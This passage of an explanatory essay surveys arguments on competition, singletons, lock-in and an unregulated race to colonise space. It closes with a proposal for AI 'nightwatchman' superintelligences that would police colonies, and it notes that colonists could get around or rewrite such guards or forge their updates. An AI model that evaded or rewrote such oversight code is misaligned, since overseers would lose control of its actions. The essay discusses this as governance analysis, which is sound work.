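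Defensive advantage has protected costly ways of life before. Foragers on remote islands such as the Andamans didn't have to compete with farmers until ships could reach the islands, and some Andamanese still live as foragers. Assadi's modern example is North Korea, which also shows that a defensive advantage can protect a tyrant. Its economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it has aimed at Seoul give it far more influence than its wealth would.

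Distance might provide a similar advantage in space. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an argument by Beren Millidge that invaders would struggle because their ships have to slow down when they arrive. Equipment at home could launch a ship, but the ship would have to carry its own fuel for braking. If it travelled at half the speed of light and its engine expelled exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, it would need about 242 tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrived. But a missile doesn't need to brake, so a rival might be able to destroy a place it couldn't capture.

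A commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimates about an 80% chance that defence would dominate in space, and concludes that unrestrained locusts would reduce the future's value by only about 20%. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about this.

Even a perfect defence protects only what a group already holds, so a slower group might keep its land and customs forever while faster rivals took almost everything still unowned. Bostrom would still call that a disaster because of the lost opportunity. Defensive advantage is therefore an answer to his claim that only a singleton could keep costly values from disappearing, but it doesn't give those values a large share of the future.

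### Multiplying the chances

Assadi assumes for the sake of argument that an evolutionary future is inevitable if none of the three conditions holds. Its probability is then at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. He doesn't estimate these probabilities, so the figures below are purely illustrative.

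| View | No world government | No strong coordination | No strong defensive advantage | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 80% | 80% | 70% | 45% |
| Middling | 60% | 70% | 50% | 21% |
| Optimistic | 40% | 50% | 20% | 4% |

The result is a lower bound because the conditions make it possible to choose the future but don't guarantee that anyone will. A world government might let competition continue, for example. The formula also assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems. If there is a 20% chance that it doesn't, the middle figure falls from 21% to about 17%.

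The weakest assumption is that nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future. Technology might keep changing too quickly for selection to settle on one way of life, or competition might happen to produce a future people would have chosen anyway. If either is possible, the true probability could be lower than the formula gives. The pessimist's 45% also isn't the probability of a catastrophe, because an evolutionary future needn't be bad. Assadi defines it by whether people would have chosen it, not by how well they live.

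The calculation is still useful because it makes people say which route they are relying on. Someone who puts the bound below 1% has to be at least 99% sure that one of the three conditions will hold.

### Tyranny with no neighbours

The most serious objection to a singleton is that it might become a tyranny. In a chapter quoted by Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He warns that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes could easily cause this one.

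Past totalitarian regimes didn't last very long. In Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Chinese people could live fairly normal lives again after Mao's death. A regime whose leaders lived for centuries, or could reliably screen their successors for loyalty, might avoid such changes. If it ruled the whole world, it would also have no free country next door to inspire its citizens or overthrow it.

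Ilya Somin, a legal scholar writing for the Cato Institute, adds that nobody could emigrate from a world government. In his example, a democratic world government has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, which adds up to a 63% chance over a century. Somin gives the figure as 37%, but that is the chance that it stays democratic. To keep the risk below 10% over a thousand years, the yearly chance would have to be about 0.01%.

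*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, argues that a totalitarian regime would have to succeed at several unlikely steps. It would first have to dominate much of the world, through conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then make its position permanent. But building a world government would complete the hardest part of the first step for any regime that later took it over.

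Power could also become dangerously concentrated without a world government. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but extreme outcome in which advanced AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Somebody could then gain overwhelming power without a treaty or a vote. Bostrom argues that a singleton created before anyone had such a lead might share the benefits more fairly. His argument is a good reason to prepare limits on concentrated power early, but a much weaker reason to give one body all the power now.

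### Stagnation and permanent mistakes

People in a badly run country can usually leave or copy a more successful neighbour, and rivals may eventually overtake it. Bostrom accepts that a bad singleton would lack these outside corrections. Caplan, as Assadi quotes him, thinks a world tyranny might even prefer to stagnate, because refusing all change is easier than working out which changes threaten the regime. Hanson expects that even a well-meaning world government would slowly decay without competition, as old firms and software often do.

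Bostrom's remedy is to keep a variety of societies inside the singleton. Provinces could try different schools or tax systems, and people could move to the ones they preferred. This would restore some of the experimentation that comes from rivalry. But the central government would have to stop the fastest-growing provinces from taking over while still letting the others learn from them. Somin concedes that a world government could make migration easier, though he notes that many governments restrict movement even within their own borders.

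Somin's better argument is that the world may not need a world government. He thinks a few major powers can solve most global problems by cooperating, and he cites the ozone treaty. He also predicted that the global minimum tax, which he opposes, was unlikely to succeed without a world government or a powerful international body. That prediction now looks too pessimistic, but the tax supports his broader point that countries can coordinate without one.

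### Could AI make an institution permanent?

So far this danger has been limited because institutions change as people die and their successors disagree with them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all the work that humans can, might remove that limit. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could preserve detailed values and run institutions that pursue them faithfully for millions of years or longer.

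Lock-in means fixing institutions or values so firmly that later generations can't change them. *What is lock-in?* gives Riedel's narrower definition, under which values are locked in if an AGI singleton holds them and they don't change over time.

Finnveden and his co-authors base their argument partly on computers' ability to copy information exactly. Judges interpreting an old constitution have to guess what its writers meant, but an institution could store whole minds that understood its aims and consult them when a dispute arose. It could also compare many copies of those minds and repair any that had changed. If it kept nine copies and followed the majority, and each copy had an independent 1% chance of being corrupted between checks, the chance that most would be corrupted at once is about one in 80 million.

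This works only if the copies fail independently. A flaw in the original design would affect all nine, and a clever argument that persuaded one to reinterpret its aims might persuade the others. Bostrom's worry about traits that emerge through learning also applies here, because an institution that never learned would probably cope badly with new problems. He suggests that an upload, before changing itself, could give a trusted overseer the power to reverse the change. That would protect against sudden mistakes better than against a gradual change in the overseers' own views.

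Finnveden and his co-authors also assume that designers can give AI the aims they intend, and that the institution is strong enough to defend itself. To have even a 50% chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need an annual risk of failure below about one in 1.4 million. Nobody has experience keeping an institution that safe. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his argument that this century could shape the very long-run future.

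If such stability is possible, it could protect care for the weak for as long as the institution lasted. It could just as easily preserve a cruel law or an honest mistake about which beings can suffer. A government in 1800 with this technology might have made slavery permanent. The best protection against such errors is to delay lock-in and make as little as possible permanent, perhaps only a rule against conquest, so that people can revise everything else. But a later generation might then abandon the values the singleton was meant to protect. No design can fully prevent that and also let people correct every mistake.

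### Suppressing rivals before they grow

A singleton might have to act against rivals who have done no harm yet, because it could be too late to stop them once they are strong. Carlsmith compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children after hearing a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Carlsmith's examples of such measures include bans on creating agents with locust-like values and limits on reproduction, economic growth and technical progress.

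These measures are harder to defend because dangerous agents may not be easy to recognise. Someone in Carlsmith's audience pointed out that the first locusts would probably be only partly locust-like. Many people already enjoy power or growth for its own sake without threatening anyone. An authority that acted early would mostly punish people like them, but it might fail if it waited.

A tax avoids part of this problem because it can apply to what agents do rather than what they are. An ambitious group could keep growing, but the tax on its growth would fund values it didn't share. The authority would still have to decide which minds deserved a subsidy, and scientists don't yet know how to tell whether a machine is conscious.

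A singleton would also have to resist pressure from those it taxed. In a democracy, an uploaded mind that made a thousand copies of itself might gain a thousand votes and use them to repeal the tax. A democratic singleton would therefore need to limit copying or stop giving every mind an equal vote, and a tyrant could abuse either power.

### How much power would it need?

A singleton that only prevented conquest and theft would be much less dangerous than one that also managed the economy. It would give every group a strong defensive advantage, so the group growing at 2% would survive and keep getting richer, but its share of total wealth would still shrink. Preventing that would require something like Bostrom's taxes and subsidies, and an authority with the power to impose those could do far more harm if the wrong people controlled it.

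Political influence is easier to protect than a share of wealth. The US Constitution gives each state two senators, and no state can lose this equal representation without its consent. Wyoming therefore has as many senators as California, which has more than 60 times as many people. A world federation could protect slow-growing members in the same way, though faster-growing members might eventually refuse to accept it.

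The political theorist Daniel Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that people are unsafe when either rival states or a single ruler goes unrestrained. He favours unions whose members bind one another so that neither a member nor the central authority can dominate. His main historical example is the United States before the Civil War, when the states kept their own militias and the central government had only a small army. He thinks nuclear weapons now make such mutual restraints necessary worldwide.

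That union broke down in 1861, and while it lasted, its states' autonomy helped protect slavery. A weak centre can't easily stop a member from mistreating its own people. A centre can also gain more power than it was meant to have. Somin observes that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power over time, especially in crises. American federal spending, for example, rose from about 3% of the economy in the late 1920s to more than 20% today.

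A divided authority with narrow powers still seems better than full central control as long as the main dangers are war and wasteful competition, because most rivals would gain from limits on both. Locusts would strengthen the case for central control, since they would use any freedom a federation left them. But they remain hypothetical, while governments have abused unchecked power many times.

Neither design would be enough if competitors could move beyond its reach. Under Bostrom's definition, even a government that ruled the whole Earth wouldn't be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to challenge it.

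## Would an unregulated race into space waste its resources?

If nobody owned the stars, they might go to whoever reached them first, as fish do in a fishery without catch limits. Robin Hanson calls these unclaimed resources the cosmic commons. He argues that a long race for them would leave the frontier to colonists who care only about staying ahead. The race might also use up much of the resources the colonists were competing for, but that depends on how much more it takes to travel faster and on whether colonists who send more ships get more stars.

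### How the frontier selects its settlers

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonisation as a repeating cycle. A "seed" lands at an unclaimed star and uses the material there to grow a colony, which later launches seeds of its own. Many break down or hit dust on the way, and the survivors start new colonies further out.

Let *x* be the distance a seed travels and *T* the time from one landing to the next, including the years the colony spends growing. A line of colonies then advances at an average speed of *x*/*T*. Let *N* be the number of seeds each colony launches, and *A* the number it has to launch for one to survive the trip. Each colony produces *G* = *N*/*A* surviving seeds on average. The colonists who hold the frontier in the long run are those whose choices

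maximise *x*/*T*, subject to *G* ≥ 1.

If *G* is below 1, the line dies out. If *G* stays above 1, the line has more survivors than it needs to continue, so some members can get ahead by launching sooner or flying further, and their descendants take over the frontier. A frontier colony therefore ends up with just one surviving seed on average, however many it launches.

Suppose each colony grows for 50 years and then launches 100 seeds at half the speed of light, and half of the remaining seeds fail every 10 light years. One seed in 100 survives a flight of 66 light years, which takes 133 years. Including the 50 years of growth, the frontier advances at 36.3% of the speed of light.

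A second line spends half its resources on music and parks, so it launches only 50 seeds per colony. It can fly only 56 light years at a time if one seed is to survive, and it averages 34.7% of the speed of light. It takes about 130 years longer than its rival to cross 1,000 light years, and by then the best stars are taken. A third line launches all 100 seeds but also flies only 56 light years at a time. Two seeds per colony survive, so the line multiplies, but it falls behind the rival as fast as the second line does.

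Nothing is left over at the frontier because a colony can always turn spare resources into more seeds or better ones. Suppose one seed in ten survives the 66-light-year flight. If stronger shielding halved the failure rate, survival would rise to 55%, and it would be worth spending up to 5.5 times the resources on each seed.

Hanson compares colonization to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. In his model, colonists use whatever supports rapid growth and move on when growth slows. He was partly trying to explain how aliens could be common when astronomers see so much unused starlight and gas. A wave of colonists might have passed through long ago and left it. So despite the paper's title, the model doesn't imply that colonists burn most of what they reach, and Hanson doesn't estimate what fraction they burn.

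### What the model assumes

Hanson, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a later and less technical chapter, sets out most of the assumptions in plain language:

- Nothing travels faster than light. Technology has stopped improving, and everyone has nearly the same technology.
- Useful resources lie mainly at places such as stars, and each place has only a limited amount that colonists can use quickly.
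- Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed stars. The first to arrive keeps the star and can defend it cheaply.
- Colonies have different aims, pass them on to their descendants and act independently.
- Seeds can't reliably fly very far without stopping, so the race takes many generations.
- The race lasts long enough for the fastest strategies to crowd out the others.

He gives at least a 5% chance that these assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

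The 1998 paper also contains little about slower colonists who might follow the first wave and live on what it left. Hanson thinks this may be the paper's most serious gap. These followers could have very different preferences and might find plenty to use. But a second wave moving at 79% of the first one's speed would cover only about half as much space.

### Racing first and spending later

In a 2012 reply to Hanson, Carl Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. One wants to fill the stars with people leading rich, happy lives, while the other has locust-like values and wants only to expand. Shulman argues that the first can compete almost as well as the second by racing just as hard until its ships reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then turning to what it values.

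The ships would have to carry instructions for that goal, but these would weigh almost nothing. The ships already need vast amounts of technical and astronomical data, and Shulman guesses that the extra instructions might slow them by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, they would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, or about four days. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) give some support to this in *Eternity in six hours*, where they calculate that one gram of diamond, with two kinds of carbon atom serving as ones and zeros, could hold about 20 times all the data in the human world at the time.

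A goal could still change over millions of years, but Shulman expects error correction to make harmful mutations far rarer than in living things. The race also has an end, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, and ships can reach only those within some billions of light years. Selection therefore has much less time to work than it would if there were always more galaxies to claim. With an endless supply, even a disadvantage of a trillionth would eventually leave the slower side with almost nothing.

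Hanson agreed that a civilisation could do this if it controlled a large part of the early frontier, but he said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. The builders still need the foresight. They could leave the final goal open by programming the probes to obey later orders, but they would have to think of that before the launch.

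Hanson's own chapter describes another way for costly values to survive. A colony might leave a few settlers behind when it launches its seeds, and Hanson says the race selects only weakly against this. In the example above, a line that kept back one seed in 100 would need less than two extra years to cross 1,000 light years. The settlers could hold their star, because capturing a developed colony would take more resources than it would gain. In time, people like them would fill most of the colonised region, and their aims might have little to do with expanding quickly.

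Shulman's argument is about who ends up with the stars, not how much of them is left. A civilisation that races as hard as the locusts also burns as much as they do. He expects it to burn less as unclaimed galaxies run out, since extra speed would then gain it little. But if the race required burning most of each galaxy along the way, a civilisation that won half of the universe would be left with much less than half of the universe's original resources.

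### What speed costs

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, asks how fast a civilisation could go if it were able to convert matter completely into energy. Suppose it makes a fraction *f* of its mass into probes and uses the rest to launch them. Their speed is then

*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. If it uses half its mass for energy, the probes travel at 87% of the speed of light. If it uses 90%, they reach 99.5%, but it has only a fifth as many probes.

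The next table gives the energy needed to launch a probe, as a multiple of the energy in the probe's own mass. It does not include the energy needed to stop.

| Speed (% of light speed) | Launch energy | Years behind a light beam after 100,000 light years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 90 | 1.3 | 11,000 |
| 99 | 6.1 | 1,010 |
| 99.9 | 21 | 100 |
| 99.99 | 70 | 10 |

Diminishing returns on speed won't end a race between equals, because the first ship to arrive gets the star even if it wins by only a day. From 99% of the speed of light onwards, each extra nine takes about three times as much energy as the one before and saves about a tenth as much time. Yet Sandberg calculates that over a billion light years, it is worth waiting a year to gain an extra billionth of the speed of light. A physical limit on speed might end the race.

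The thin gas between the stars may limit how fast ships can travel. It hits a ship travelling at 87% of the speed of light as a beam of protons carrying 46 kilowatts per square metre, about 34 times the power of sunlight at Earth's distance from the sun. Sandberg estimates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of the speed of light. A thin rod could go faster because less gas would hit it. *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium* (2026) also treats the gas as a problem of heat and materials, because the gas does little to slow a ship.

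If all sides can reach the same top speed, a head start matters more. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, considers a civilisation that sets out after seeing a distant rival expanding. A higher practical speed limit helps the latecomer only up to a point, after which the rival's head start outweighs the gain.

Launching early isn't always best. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends probes straight to a target 200 light years away, and they arrive after 240 years. The poorer group would need 361 years to fly there directly, but it would arrive after 214 years if it first settled nearby stars and used their resources for a faster launch. The richer group could have won by doing the same, so a sensible racer would probably build up its resources before using them on a distant launch.

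Sandberg concludes that speed needn't use up much of what colonists can reach, even at the most extreme speed limit he considers. That limit comes from the faint microwave radiation that fills space, which Yurtsever and Wilkinson studied as a hazard to ships in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (2015). At high enough speeds, collisions with this radiation create pairs of particles and heat the hull. One solar system could supply the material to launch probes at 87% of the speed of light. Launching them at the extreme limit would take about 100 million times as much, but with about 10^22 stars in reach, 100 million solar systems would be only one part in 100 trillion.

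### Two rivals and a second galaxy

The computer engineer Wei Dai is less optimistic. In a 2026 discussion, *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, he gives an example in which two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Player A burns an amount *a* of its half on colonisation, and player B burns *b*. Each wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to what it burned, so A ends up with

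0.5 − *a* + *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Burning a little more costs A that amount from its first galaxy and gains it *b*/(*a* + *b*)² times that amount from the second. A should keep burning until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens when

*b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1.

B faces the same choice, so in equilibrium *a* = *b*. The condition becomes 1/(4*a*) = 1, so each player burns 0.25 of a galaxy, half of what it owned. They still split the second galaxy equally, so each finishes with 0.75. If they had agreed to divide it and burned almost nothing, each would have had nearly 1.

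Neither can simply stop, because if B burned only 0.01, A could burn 0.09, win 90% of the second galaxy and finish with 1.31. More rivals increase the waste. If ten players each owned a tenth of the first galaxy, each would burn 90% of its holding and win only a tenth of the second.

Dai challenged the strategy-stealing assumption with an example that illustrates its limits. Each player copies the other perfectly and neither falls behind, but together they destroy a quarter of the resources.

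The weak point is the formula for dividing the second galaxy, because it always lets a player win a larger share by spending more. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that this is realistic. He thinks a civilisation could send an enormous number of probes at nearly top speed with a very small fraction of its resources, and that using more would then gain it nothing. He isn't very confident and says he hasn't looked into it seriously. Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations support his view. They estimate that about six hours of the sun's output, or about one part in seven trillion of what it will emit over the next five billion years, could launch the colonisation of every galaxy in reach.

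The waste in Dai's example depends heavily on when further spending stops helping. If spending beyond 0.01 of a galaxy has no effect, each player burns 0.01, they split the second galaxy, and each finishes with 0.99.

### More ships, and war

Dai concedes that ever more speed may gain a player little, but he thinks a player could still gain by sending more colony ships and warships to escort them. Sandberg similarly allows that once both sides have reached the speed limit, they may launch extra probes as "lottery tickets", in the hope that one gets lucky.

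If luck decides which probe reaches a star first, a side with three times as many probes as its rival should win about three quarters of the stars. This is Dai's formula, and the waste it predicts doesn't fall when probes take fewer resources to build. If each probe takes half as much, each side sends twice as many and uses the same total. Greenblatt's argument therefore depends both on probes taking few resources and on there being a point beyond which extra probes stop winning stars.

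War could waste resources directly, and Dai argues that even the possibility of war puts cautious players at a disadvantage. He illustrates this with a game between a cautious player and a reckless one. The cautious player values winning at 3, the other side's victory at 2 and mutual ruin at 0. The reckless player values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. The cautious player moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If it passes, the reckless player gets the same choice. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

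The reckless player would press the button, because a 60% chance of winning is better than 50%. The cautious player can therefore expect only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 if it passes, compared with 1.8 if it presses the button itself and 2 if it surrenders. It surrenders, so nobody presses the button and nothing is wasted, but the player who cared about avoiding ruin loses everything.

Sandberg thinks invaders would usually leave settled stars alone, because the owner could destroy the resources rather than give them up. This threat protects the owner only if the attacker wants those resources. Fighting could also push both sides to use energy early. Sandberg argues that most of the energy's value lies in the very distant future, when a colder universe will allow far more computation with the same energy. By his estimate, using it too early could reduce its value by a factor of 10^30, a much bigger loss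 than the fuel for the race.

Another participant in the discussion once thought Hanson was probably right, but now sees about a 30% chance that settling the galaxy without coordination would waste most of its resources.

### The physics that would decide it

The answer may depend mostly on how quickly colonists can extract a star's energy. A star like the sun shines for about 10 billion years, so colonists who captured all its light for 10,000 years and then moved on would use only a millionth of its lifetime output. But Dai suggests that they might convert a star's mass into energy quickly by feeding it to small black holes, which give off radiation. In that case the race would consume the stars too, which are the thick trunks in Hanson's wildfire analogy.

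The distance a ship can travel without stopping also matters, because it determines how many generations the race takes. If ships can reach a whole galaxy in one or two trips, selection has little time to produce locusts. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (Muehlhauser 2014), Sandberg estimates that a single unshielded probe could cross more than a billion parsecs between galaxies (a parsec is about 3.3 light years), but only about 1,000 parsecs inside a galaxy, where there is much more dust. The number of probes needed for one to survive grows exponentially with distance. A trip of 10,000 parsecs, about a third of the way across our galaxy, would take roughly 22,000 probes.

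Sandberg thinks shielding could solve this problem, at least for builders who can place individual atoms. But nobody knows how many of the larger, more dangerous grains there are, because they are hard to observe. He considers measuring them one of the most useful next steps.

Stopping at the other end may cost far more than launching. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how heavy a probe would have to be at launch to deliver a 30-gram machine that could build copies of itself, if it braked with a rocket:

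| Speed (% of light speed) | Antimatter rocket | Fusion rocket | Fission rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79 grams | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
| 80 | 208 grams | 14 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 99 | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | 2.9 × 10^24 tonnes |

Going from 80% to 99% of the speed of light makes a probe about 15 times heavier with antimatter and about 94 million times heavier with fusion. A fission probe built for 99% would be heavier than Jupiter. So near-maximal speed takes few resources only if a civilisation has a very efficient way to slow its probes down.

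A magnetic sail, a large loop of superconducting wire that pushes against charged particles in space, might let a probe brake without fuel. One study that Sandberg cites implies that it could slow a probe from 99% of the speed of light in about two centuries. But Bailer-Jones (2026), in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, says such sails would be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh tonnes even if engineers developed lighter materials, so they would suit only heavy ships. That would rule out a 30-gram payload with a few kilograms of equipment.

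All these estimates assume technology far beyond anything engineers have built. Bailer-Jones calculates that a probe would have to travel about 1,500 times faster than Voyager 1 to reach the nearest star in 50 years, and even that speed is only 8.5% of the speed of light. The estimates also depend heavily on their assumptions. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that if each copying machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams and the fusion engines were 45% less efficient than planned, launching all the probes would take a billion years instead of hours.

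Finally, how much the race wastes depends on whether defenders can easily keep newcomers out of a galaxy they have settled. If they can, extra ships are useful only until someone lands, so the race for each star is short. Otherwise, each side may have to keep putting resources into warships long after every star has an owner.

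## Could limits be enforced across interstellar distances?

An agreement not to race to claim stars would be hard to enforce, because news of a breach could take longer to arrive than any civilisation has yet lasted. Suppose a colony conquers a settled galaxy two million light years from its nearest neighbours. The news would take two million years to reach them, and their fleet would take at least two million more to arrive. By the earlier calculation for slow detection, the threat of retaliation would deter the colony only if it discounted the future at less than about 0.00002% a year.

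A machine might be that patient, but it would also have to believe that the punishment would come. If the punishers have a one-in-a-million chance each year of collapsing or ceasing to care, the chance that they will still be willing to act after four million years is only about 2%. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), a proposal from a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, adds that no one in particular would be responsible for punishing the attacker, so whoever controls each nearby galaxy would prefer to leave it to the others.

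Voluntary deals have the same problem. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to run computers that produce as much pleasure as possible, because Andy in the Andromeda galaxy values that. In return, Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. From a distance, computers running copies of Earl might look the same as computers producing pleasure. Even if Earl can tell them apart, he will have kept his side of the deal for two million years before he learns that Andy is cheating.

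Limits would be easier to enforce at nearby stars. A response to a breach at the nearest one could arrive in about 8.5 years, less time than it took to expose the Soviet germ weapons programme. Day-to-day government would still be difficult. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, but a message to the nearest star takes more than four years. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, is less worried about delays of years or decades, partly because future people may live much longer.

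### Dividing the stars before anyone leaves

One answer is to settle who owns what while everyone is still close enough to negotiate. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, included in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, is a modest start. It lets every country explore and use space, but forbids countries to appropriate any part of it by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, "or by any other means". It also bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit and military bases on the Moon. Governments must supervise their companies' activities in space, and they keep jurisdiction over the objects they launch.

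The treaty doesn't mention mining. No country can own the Moon's south pole, but the text leaves unclear whether a company that digs up ice there owns the ice. A 1979 agreement declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020), a non-binding political commitment, is more favourable to miners. The governments that signed it affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". On this reading, lunar ice is like fish from the high seas, which belong to whoever catches them although nobody owns the water. The signatories can also declare temporary "safety zones" around their operations, where they expect others to coordinate with them first, but they promise to respect free access to every part of the Moon.

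The distinction between the ice and the ground makes sense for a small mine but would mean little at another star, where a colony that captured all the light and broke up the planets would leave nothing for anyone else to use. A country can also leave the Outer Space Treaty with one year's notice, so its obligations could end long before its probe reached even the nearest star.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario includes more ambitious rules. According to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group moved this material to an epilogue and a supplement because it worried that auctions of galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critical blog post, describes a system that distributes claims to space widely, lets people sell them and guarantees some universal rights. The supplement also considers releasing 10%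 of the resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium.

The post's main objection is that rich people would buy up the claims, as a few buyers did when Russia gave its citizens shares in state companies in the 1990s. Iceland's tradable fishing quotas became concentrated in a similar way. The post would ban all sales of the claims, because in the far future a person's resources may determine how long they can live. The ban would also prevent some trades that benefit both sides. Staged releases would let people correct early mistakes, but someone could claim more in later rounds by copying themselves, unless the rules counted all the copies as one person.

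In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are less worried about who gets the resources first. They argue that clear, medium-sized property rights usually work best, even if they go to whoever arrives first. Common ownership weakens people's incentive to put resources to use, while very small shares make it expensive to assemble enough for a large project. Early owners don't necessarily stay dominant either. Standard Oil once controlled most American oil refining but doesn't dominate the world market today.

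That example depends partly on a government that could break up the company and on competitors that could reach its customers. A colony that owned a whole galaxy might not need customers, and perhaps no government could break it up. Giving resources to the first arrival also rewards racing, as open access did in the halibut fishery. Goldstein and Salib imagine a hierarchy of federations whose rules become weaker as they cover more space. This would leave colonies a lot of freedom, but someone would still have to enforce the few rules that covered everyone.

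### Keeping everyone at home

Governments could instead stop colonists from leaving, and in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* (2021), Hanson predicts that they will want to. He expects a strong world government to develop within a few centuries and to regulate economic competition, population growth and changes in values. An independent colony could drop those rules, grow faster and eventually outcompete its home world, so the government would have to ban such colonies or control them tightly.

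Distant colonies would be difficult to control, because colonists couldn't wait years for approval of every decision. They also couldn't take part in government as equals without slowing down its decisions. Hanson therefore thinks the government may ban colonies beyond some manageable distance.

One lasting escape could undo the ban, because the escapees' descendants could fill the space that everyone else had left alone. If the chance of such an escape were one in 10,000 each year, the ban would have a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Hanson points out that the problem gets worse with more colonies, greater distances and better technology.

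Inspectors might spot a starship launch more easily than a person crossing a border, because a launch takes unusual equipment and a lot of energy. But with antimatter engines, the smallest of Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would weigh less than a bar of soap. A ban on starships might at first be as easy to enforce as the limits on battleships, then become much harder to enforce as the ships got smaller.

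A ban would also keep everyone exposed to the same disasters. Ćirković argues that a species confined to Earth will eventually die out in a natural catastrophe, and that a government strong enough to confine it would have to be repressive. A temporary restriction would have smaller drawbacks. One reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggests increasing people's resources tenfold at a time inside the solar system and studying what goes wrong at each step before anyone leaves.

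### A guard on every ship

The third answer is to send the enforcer with the probes. Forethought proposes requiring every probe that leaves the solar system to carry a "nightwatchman", an artificial superintelligence that enforces a short list of rules. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state limited to protecting property, enforcing contracts and defending people from attack.

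The proposal develops a passing remark in the *AI 2040* space supplement, which suggests such a guard as one way to stop colonies from seizing others' resources. Forethought credits the idea to earlier sources, including an online comment by Avi Parrack. Parrack long opposed strict space governance because he feared tyranny and permanent mistakes. He became more open to it partly because he concluded that some catastrophes could spread even if colonies could easily defend themselves.

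The nightwatchman would have to stay stronger than anything the colonists could build, so it would monitor heavy industry and any new superintelligence. It would let a ship leave only if the ship carried a copy of the nightwatchman and obeyed the rules against wasteful racing. If every early probe carried a copy, every later colony would have one too, however far people spread. But a single ship that left without one could found any number of unguarded colonies, and a nightwatchman sent later might never catch up. Forethought therefore wants nightwatchmen in place before anyone launches a probe that could win a race.

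Its code would forbid three things:

- seizing other people's resources, including by racing to claim them
- doing anything that could destroy the universe
- creating suffering on an astronomical scale.

Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves. They could also ask the nightwatchmen to enforce contracts, which would solve Earl's problem with Andy. Forethought is less sure whether the nightwatchmen should collect taxes for public goods such as scientific research.

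The second rule exists mainly because of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger it deliberately. Ćirković considers the idea pure speculation. If it is possible, punishment is useless because nobody would survive to carry it out.

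One failure could then be enough to destroy everything. With 100 billion settled star systems, keeping the total risk below 1% would require each system's risk to stay below about one in 10 trillion. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software could make the guards this reliable. But mathematical verification shows only that a program follows its specification. Engineers might be able to specify when a ship may leave, but defining suffering in a way that covers every possible mind would be much harder.

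Legitimate authorities could update the code, for example after a vote or when somebody discovered a new way to destroy the universe. Updates would travel no faster than light, and the expansion of the universe would eventually put distant colonies out of reach. A vote among colonies spread across two million light years would take at least two million years. So most colonists would probably live under rules chosen before the first ships left. Anyone who could forge an update might gain control of every colony that received it.

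### What could go wrong with the guards

Forethought concedes that the proposal would lock in whatever code people chose. The code could block moral progress if it is too broad or too hard to change, and hostile colonists could get around it or rewrite it if it is too narrow or too easy to change. Forethought argues that this may still be close to the least lock-in that can prevent a catastrophe, since a superintelligence that made every important decision would leave people much less freedom. The guards could also switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had separated the galaxies for good. After that, a disaster in one galaxy couldn't reach another, though nobody would be left to prevent extreme suffering.

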